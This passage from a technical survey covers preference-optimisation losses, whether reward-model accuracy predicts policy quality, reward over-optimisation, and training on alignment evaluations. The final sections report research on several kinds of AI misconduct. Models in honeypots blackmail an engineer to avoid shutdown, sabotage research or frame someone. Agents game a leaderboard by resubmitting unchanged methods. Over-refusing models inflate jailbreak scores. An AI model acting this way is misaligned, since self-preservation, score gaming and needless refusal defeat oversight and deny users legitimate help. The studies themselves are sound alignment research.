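Zhao and colleagues did this with ordinal preference optimisation (OPO), which scores responses as DPO does and uses NeuralNDCG as the loss. They collected nine responses to each prompt, four from UltraFeedback and five from a Llama-3-8B model, and graded them from 0 to 1 with a reward model. They kept the best two, the worst two and four of the other five. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, as judged by a separate preference model and by GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

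| Loss | 0.5B model, preference judge | 0.5B model, AlpacaEval | 7B model, preference judge | 7B model, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 60.8% | 58.0% | 71.9% | 74.8% |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.8% | 57.2% | 85.3% | 82.8% |
| LambdaRank | 62.3% | 58.7% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| ApproxNDCG | 61.5% | 58.2% | 82.0% | 85.8% |
| OPO | 64.3% | 61.6% | 85.0% | 87.5% |

For the preference judge, most of the improvement over ordinary DPO comes from using more pairs. Replacing the logistic loss on all pairs with NDCG adds 0.4 points for the small model and subtracts 0.4 for the large one, both well within sampling error. OPO leads more clearly on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, it trails LambdaRank with both models. Averaged over all four evaluations of the 7B model, the two are almost level, at 80.9% and 80.7%.

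The range of the labels may be part of the reason. The labels lie between 0 and 1, where the gain $2^y-1$ is nearly a straight line, and replacing the gain with the label itself hardly changed the preference judge's results. NDCG also has little room to vary. Five responses with labels of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have an NDCG of 0.68 in the worst order. Removing Sinkhorn scaling had a much larger effect, lowering the small model's win rate from 64.3% to 57.3%.

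*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) changes both the sort and the score. Its loss, diffNDCG, sorts the responses with an odd-even sorting network, which has eight layers of partial swaps for eight responses. Each swap uses a curve that approaches 0 and 1 slowly, in proportion to the inverse of the score difference, so its gradient fades much less than a sigmoid's when two responses' scores are far apart. The network's soft permutation matrix is already doubly stochastic, so diffNDCG needs no Sinkhorn scaling.

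NeuralNDCG sorts the gains, whereas diffNDCG sorts the labels and then converts them to gains:

$$\mathrm{diffNDCG}=\frac1Z\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{2^{(\hat P y)_j}-1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

An even mixture of labels 1 and 0 then has a gain of 0.41 instead of 0.5. This small bias disappears as the sort becomes exact.

The new score uses the policy's average log-probability per token and leaves out the starting model, so training aims at likelihood accuracy. The score also includes a term that favours lower-ranked responses, based on their true rank and a running average of past scores at that rank. A better response has to overcome this term to score higher, so the term acts like a margin that grows with the difference in rank.

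Zhou and colleagues trained two small Qwen1.5 models on Anthropic's prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | 0.5B model | 1.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 28.3% | 47.6% |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.9% | 56.2% |
| LambdaRank weights (LiPO) | 35.6% | 63.0% |
| Permutahedron projection | 37.6% | 61.9% |
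| PiRank | 26.1% | 50.7% |
| PiRank with the new score | 42.4% | 66.6% |
| diffNDCG with the new score | 42.8% | 69.1% |

The full method scored highest for both models, although its results had a reported spread of 5 points for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. PiRank, an older smoothed ranking loss, gained about 16 points from the new score alone, coming within half a point of diffNDCG on the smaller model. With DPO's score, diffNDCG reached 38.3% on that model, about the same as the permutahedron projection. The method's lead therefore comes more from how it scores responses than from how it smooths the sort.

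With Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, the full method won 26.5% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.3% for LambdaRank weights and 15.1% for DPO. On MT-Bench it scored 7.3 out of 10, the same as DPO and 0.1 below LambdaRank weights. Zhou and colleagues also replaced NDCG's logarithmic discount with three others, including $1/r$ and $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the rank. GPT-4 win rates for the 0.5B model stayed between 40.4% and 43.4%, a range smaller than the spread between runs, so the choice of discount made no measurable difference.

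## Whether higher preference agreement gives a better model

Developers compare reward models mainly by preference accuracy, but their aim is a better policy (the language model being trained). A reward model affects the policy only through its scores for the responses that the policy generates during training. Those responses can differ from the ones in a test set, and they change as the policy learns. A more accurate reward model may therefore fail to produce a better policy. Researchers have measured the gap between metric and aim more thoroughly for preference accuracy than for most other metrics.

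### Over-optimisation

Collecting human ratings throughout training is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained and validated proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

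Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, in this case with PPO, a common policy gradient method. They measured each method's distance from the initial policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

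With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold reward, measured from its starting value:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

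Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

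They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. In their experiment, agreement with the judge was therefore a reasonable guide to how well a proxy would withstand optimisation. But their validation pairs came from the policy itself, while public benchmarks often use pairs from other sources.

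Independent normal noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline, because selecting on a metric with such noise still raises expected quality, as in the earlier example of picking the best of 100 candidates. The proxy must therefore make larger or more systematic errors on the responses that optimisation favours. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes such errors in practice, such as high scores for long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or for rare tokens. The training reward keeps climbing, but results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

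### Other methods and more data

Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4-judged win rates and found that these win rates followed the reinforcement-learning formula. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Penalising long responses changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

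Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which each response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and the policy may diverge by at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

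$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from $K$ follows from the inequality $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, which relates the gain to the divergence and holds for every positive $t$. The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $M$ exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the others. The policy can at best pick the best relevant response among those $2M$, and the expected maximum of a set of normal variables grows very slowly with the size of the set.

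With $p=1$, the data limit is $3.77\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.16\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the permitted divergence in proportion to $\ln M$.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, choosing among up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but it hardly distinguishes the first two curves. The larger proxies, also with noise-free labels, gave clearer support for $\sqrt{\ln M}$. All the tests selected or reweighted existing responses, and none trained a policy.

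The theory also explains only why the gain levels off, not why it later falls. The proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the available comparisons, so allowing more divergence never lowers the expected true reward. A real proxy can be confidently wrong, and the fall that Gao and colleagues measured depends on such errors.

### Equal accuracy, different speeds

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas policy gradient also depends on the differences between them. Take a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response $y$ to a prompt, which softmax turns into the probability $\pi(y)$. If training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps and there is no KL penalty,

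$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),\qquad V=\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward and $V$ is its average over the policy's own responses. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, every bracket is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a policy produces two responses with equal probability. One reward model scores the better response 1 point higher, and another scores it 0.01 points higher. Both rank the pair correctly. Raising the better response's probability to 90% takes 6.6 units of training time with the first model and 664 with the second. Best-of-$n$ sampling would choose the same responses with either model.

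In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this separation by the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement in either the true reward or the proxy reward is at least proportional to this variance to the power $-\tfrac13$, however accurate the reward model is. In the example, the variance is 10,000 times smaller with the second model, so the lower bound on the time is about 22 times higher. The actual time is 100 times longer.

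With only two responses, multiplying all the rewards by 100 would solve the problem. With many responses, most of a reward model's range can go to responses that the policy almost never produces, and increasing the scale would magnify those differences too. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing variances.

They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that orders almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model makes training faster because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. Because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to produce, one reward model can be better for one policy and worse for another.

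To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They built five proxies from different mixtures of pairs, some sampled from the policy and some from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences in the true reward without changing its ranking of responses. The table shows three of the five mixtures, the compressed model and the true reward.

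| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the policy's gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with the average of its variance and overall accuracy.

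The negative correlation arises partly because Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. All the coefficients are also imprecise because there were so few reward models. The experiment shows that relying on accuracy alone can mislead, not that accuracy is harmful. When training continued, the true reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore still matters later in training, although developers often stop after a few epochs.

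High variance is not enough either. In a further test with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Preference accuracy penalises every misordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of an error depends on which responses the policy already favours, and that some errors speed up learning.

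Their main example shows how a mediocre response can take probability from the best one. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many bad responses with rewards of −1 share the remaining 79%. The average reward is −0.62. By the formula above, $\theta$ rises at a rate of 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the best response's probability falls, even though training uses the true reward.

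The policy then gets stuck. If the mediocre response reaches 99.9% probability and the best drops to 0.1%, the average reward is 0.8 and the push on the best response is only 0.0002, about 80 times weaker than at the start. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response −1 would avoid this. The average reward would start at −0.98, the mediocre response would get a slight downward push, and the best response would become more likely from the beginning.

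Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response's initial probability, $q$, is small enough. Up to constants, escaping the trap takes at least $q^{-14/13}$ units of time, while training with the helpful error takes at most $q^{-1}$. For $q$ of one in a million, these bounds differ by a factor of only 2.9, so the proof alone is not evidence of a large slowdown. Their simulations do show long plateaus that lengthen as $q$ falls.

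The same analysis sorts other errors by their effect.

| Error in the reward model | Usual effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: training can favour the bad response |
| A bad, likely response scores above average but below the best | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Harmless, unless it is the best response |
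| A very unlikely response gets the wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre response, likelier than the best, gets a low score | Helpful: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The theorem rules out harm from errors about unlikely responses only when those responses start with a low enough probability, and this threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This matters for over-optimisation because an error that has no effect early in training can still do damage later.

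The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy. The main result also assumes that changing the probability of one response has no direct effect on the scores of the others. In a real language model, the scores of similar responses change together. Learning a mediocre response that resembles the best one can therefore help the model learn the best one, and Shang and colleagues show that the trap need not occur when the two are similar.

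They found a similar trap in ordinary training. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When it initially satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked.

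### Accuracy that discounts harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to adjust preference accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a misordered pair as an error only if the rejected response also scores at least as high as the policy's average. With one rejected response $y^-$ per preferred response $y^+$, it is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(s)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\mathbb 1\Big[s(x,y^-)<\max\big\{s(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

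where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of responses sampled from the policy. If that average is 0, a reward model that scores the preferred response −0.8 and the rejected one −0.5 has the order wrong but gets full credit, because training would discourage both responses. The adjustment can be too generous, since it also forgives a low score for the best response the policy could give.

They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated with the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible improvement. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce did not help consistently.

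The correlation was still below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and negative in some settings, even though Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to train the policies. Scores on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, were much less predictive. Accuracy therefore captures only part of what makes a reward model useful, even when harmless errors are excluded.

### What benchmark scores predict

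Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, for one use of reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, a reward model has to score one good response above three worse ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

To test the benchmark, they took prompts from seven standard evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. They generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet had preference training. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

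They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine evaluations before training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, provided the reward model suited the policy being trained.

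A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more than the reward model's benchmark score. Results dropped sharply when the two came from different lineages, for example when Malik and colleagues built the reward model on Llama's own instruction-tuned model instead of a Tulu model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and they advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model.

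The difference between the two uses fits the theory. Best-of-16 sampling needs only the right order among responses from a fixed policy, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. It also applies little optimization pressure, with a KL divergence of just 1.8. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the score differences and moves the policy towards responses that the benchmark may not contain. A reward model from another lineage might have low variance or low accuracy on the policy's own responses, but Malik and colleagues did not measure which.

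In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the prediction by testing for individual preferences. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of generally good responses to questions on subjects such as art and lifestyle. In each pair, only one response meets the needs of the user who asked. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject.

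They used six reward models to choose among 16 responses from a language model with half a billion parameters, and then to train it with PPO. Another language model judged the results against each user's needs. The benchmark's rank correlation with these judgements was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

The advantage is weak evidence for the new benchmark. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues show that they measured each model's accuracy precisely, but this does not make up for having so few models. The comparison also favored their benchmark over its rivals, because they used the same questions and the same lists of user needs to build its pairs and to judge the policies.

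| Study | Pairs used to measure accuracy | Use of the reward model | Number of reward models | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | low across lineages |
| Shang and colleagues | the policy's training prompts | RLOO | 13 for each of four policies | below 0.4, sometimes negative |
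| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench | Best of 16 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 |

RLOO is another policy gradient method. The 0.87 figure is a Pearson correlation, and the others are rank correlations. The studies also measured results differently: Malik and colleagues used standard evaluations, many with checkable answers, while Shang and colleagues used another reward model's score. The coefficients are therefore not strictly comparable, but the evidence that preference accuracy predicts good results is much stronger for selecting responses than for reinforcement learning.

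### When the judges want different things

Most of these experiments assume a single true reward. Real preference data pools the choices of many people, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well a policy trained on pooled choices serves the average user. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $b$ sets how decisively users choose. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

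Some distortion is unavoidable because a comparison only partly reveals how much a user cares. For example, suppose that $b=5$ and that 20% of users have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for every other response. The other 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for every other response. A then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with each of the other responses, and those responses tie with one another. Yet A has an average utility of 0.20, while each of the others has 0.08.

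The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it shifts the odds of a choice much less than ten times as far, because a user can't choose A more than 100% of the time. A reward model could match the pooled preferences perfectly and still have no reason to favour A. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

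when there are many possible responses. For $b=5$, this is 2.5.

RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to its initial policy. Suppose 97% of users have utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for responses A, B and C, while the other 3% have utilities of 0, 1 and 0. C appears in comparisons 200 times as often as A or B. B beats C in 3.6% of their comparisons and A beats C in 3.2% of theirs, so the fitted reward is higher for B than for A. A beats B in 71% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to change the result.

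If the initial policy almost never produces C and the KL divergence is limited, the trained policy can effectively only shift between A and B. Training favors B, with an average utility of 0.03, although A would give 0.194. A reward model that ranked A above B would have a preference accuracy only about 0.1 percentage points higher, which few benchmarks could detect, but the resulting policy would have more than six times the average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with $b$, and that DPO has the same distortion in their model.

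Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. It does not give each response a score. Instead, it looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy within the same KL limit. To prove the guarantee, Gölz and colleagues bound the S-shaped preference curve with straight lines. With $U$ for average utility, the share of comparisons that policy $\pi$ wins against $\pi'$ is at most

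$$\frac12+\frac b4\,U(\pi)-\Big(\sigma(b)-\frac12\Big)U(\pi')$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. Substituting these two policies for $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and rearranging gives the limit above.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure distortion in a real population. The proof of exponential distortion also relies on comparisons that use responses very different from those the initial policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the initial policy, but for large $b$ the worst-case distortion is still at least about $b$, roughly twice the limit for Nash learning.

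## Training on alignment evaluations

A reward model influences a policy only indirectly, so higher preference accuracy may not improve the policy. Alignment evaluations measure the policy's behaviour directly, by recording how often a language model deceives, flatters, sabotages or otherwise misbehaves in test situations. An obvious way to lower these rates is to train on the tests, or on something similar. Several studies from 2026 measured whether the resulting models also behave better in other situations.

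### How a test becomes a training target

Developers rarely replace the score of an alignment evaluation with a smooth approximation. The model writes a response, a program or another language model grades it, and the score is the share of responses that pass. Each grade is pass or fail, so it can't be differentiated. But the model samples its words from a probability distribution that changes smoothly with its parameters, so its probability of misbehaving does too, and no approximation is needed to make it smooth.

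Reinforcement learning uses the evaluation's grade as the reward, and a policy gradient estimates how the average grade changes with the parameters. The training signal is weak when failures are rare, because methods such as GRPO get no gradient from a group of responses with equal grades. If the model misbehaves in 22% of its responses to a prompt, only 2% of groups of 16 responses contain no misbehaviour, compared with 85% of groups if it misbehaves in 1% of responses.

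Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model on examples of good behaviour in situations like those in the test. Its loss is the negative log-probability of each example response, which makes it a surrogate. Suppose every example shows good behaviour. Let $q$ be the distribution of example responses to a prompt, $\pi$ the policy, and $p$ the policy's misbehaviour rate. The loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between the two, and Jensen's inequality gives

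$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=-\sum_{y}q(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\ \ge\ -\ln\sum_{y:\,q(y)>0}\pi(y)\ \ge\ -\ln(1-p)$$

so $p\le 1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)}$. The loss is therefore consistent with the evaluation, provided the test situations come from the same source as the examples. In practice the bound guarantees little, because the excess adds up over the whole response. An excess of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then allows a misbehaviour rate of 99.995%.

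Developers can also train many models in different ways and keep the one with the best score. This doesn't require the score to be differentiable, but the selected model's score is partly due to luck, as in the earlier example of picking the best of 100.

Much of the work on smooth losses doesn't apply here, because there is no sorting operation to smooth and no smoothing temperature to tune. Both gaps remain, since a model can fit its training examples closely but fail the test, or pass the test but misbehave in other situations.

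### Fine-tuning on honeypots

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes both gaps in Anthropic's own models. In 2025 the company had reported that AI models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues measured this kind of behaviour with three honeypots, which are tests that tempt the model to do something wrong, in this case to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the wrong option 22% of the time.

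The researchers first trained on situations like those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A language model then filtered the transcripts, leaving about 10,000 in which the AI declined the unethical option. Fine-tuning on them reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the score of the preference model used in Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well, which the researchers attribute to the preference model judging such situations poorly.

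Next they kept the same kind of scenario but changed the responses. While generating the transcripts, they added instructions to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed these instructions before training. In the new responses, the AI still declined the wrong option but also reasoned about its ethical obligations. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and almost tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

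| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | | 22% |
| Honeypots, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, AI declines and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | | 19% |

The drop from 15% to 3% came from better responses to similar prompts. The amount of data does not explain the drop, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset. They do not have a full explanation, but one possible reason is that declining the wrong option takes only a few tokens of a long transcript, while the reasons for declining provide a training signal over many more.

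The gains on the honeypots did not carry over to Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the honeypots can no longer detect misalignment, even though most of it remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on such honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

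### Training on advice instead

The most efficient dataset in the study differed from the test. In its dialogues, a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice, for example about a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI only replies. Training on three million tokens of these dialogues produced honeypot results as good as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment.

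An ablation shows that the difference between the training data and the test cannot explain the improvement by itself. In the last step of producing the dialogues, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on dialogues without this step gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, barely better than with no training, even though those dialogues were just as unlike the honeypots. An experiment that rewrote the honeypot responses in the same way would show how much the difference in situation adds.

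The researchers also tried many variants of their datasets and used the honeypots to compare them. The lowest rates are therefore partly a result of selection, though a fall from 22% to 1% is too large to be due to chance.

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on a test sensible for a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). In that case, the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix. The honeypots, however, are only a sample of a much broader failure, so training on them may remove the symptom without treating the cause.

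### Agents that optimise several benchmarks

Training towards tests gave better results when researchers used several tests at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training program, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU and received the trained model's scores. The agents shared a leaderboard and could build on one another's code. They knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to copy responses from a stronger model.

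Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers measured headroom closed, which is the share of the distance to a perfect score that training covered:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 20%. A method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following.

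| Failure | Model | Headroom closed | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | choices in text adventures |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | an agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | another family of attacks |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | two-person scenes, new occupations |
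| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | another regulation, same benchmark |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | unseen games, same benchmark |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | science questions |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | another dataset, repeated pushback |

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test. A judge rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

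The audit is the stronger evidence because the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so for those methods only the audit was a held-out evaluation. The headroom figures are the most inflated, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score.

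The choice of training loss also mattered. In a separate test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning but let them build any data they liked within the rules. The best method closed only 4.5% of the headroom. Allowing self-distillation raised this to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% with no restriction. In self-distillation, the model learns to match the output probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, such as one given the question without the user's pressure. Each condition was run only once, but the gap between 4.5% and 18.7% is large.

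### What happens with one benchmark

Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection search, in which the agents worked on stopping a model from following instructions hidden in the data it is processing, but scored them on only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but the figures were −11.9% and 2.0% on the two Tensor Trust benchmarks that the original search had included. It would have scored zero under the usual geometric mean.

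The same method closed 69.4% of the headroom on InjecAgent, a fourth prompt-injection benchmark that was also held out of training. The training therefore generalized beyond its own benchmark, but not to every test of the same failure. A developer who checked only one held-out benchmark might have thought the problem was almost solved (from InjecAgent) or that the training was useless (from Tensor Trust).

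A larger repeat with jailbreaks gave a clearer negative result. Each of three teams of eight agents optimised a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the headroom on its team's benchmark. On the other scores in the jailbreak suite, each team's winner averaged within 0.03 of the untrained model. That average combines resistance to jailbreaks with the share of harmless requests the model answers, so the small difference may partly reflect gains and losses that cancel out.

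In the jailbreak runs, a model could also get a high score by refusing more requests, because the test was made of harmful ones. On one of the benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80% of the headroom, compared with 29% for methods that passed. The worst model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

### The top of the leaderboard

Chen and colleagues tested whether higher benchmark scores always meant safer behaviour. For two failures, they audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard to see whether the audit results kept improving up to the top.

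| Position on the leaderboard | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
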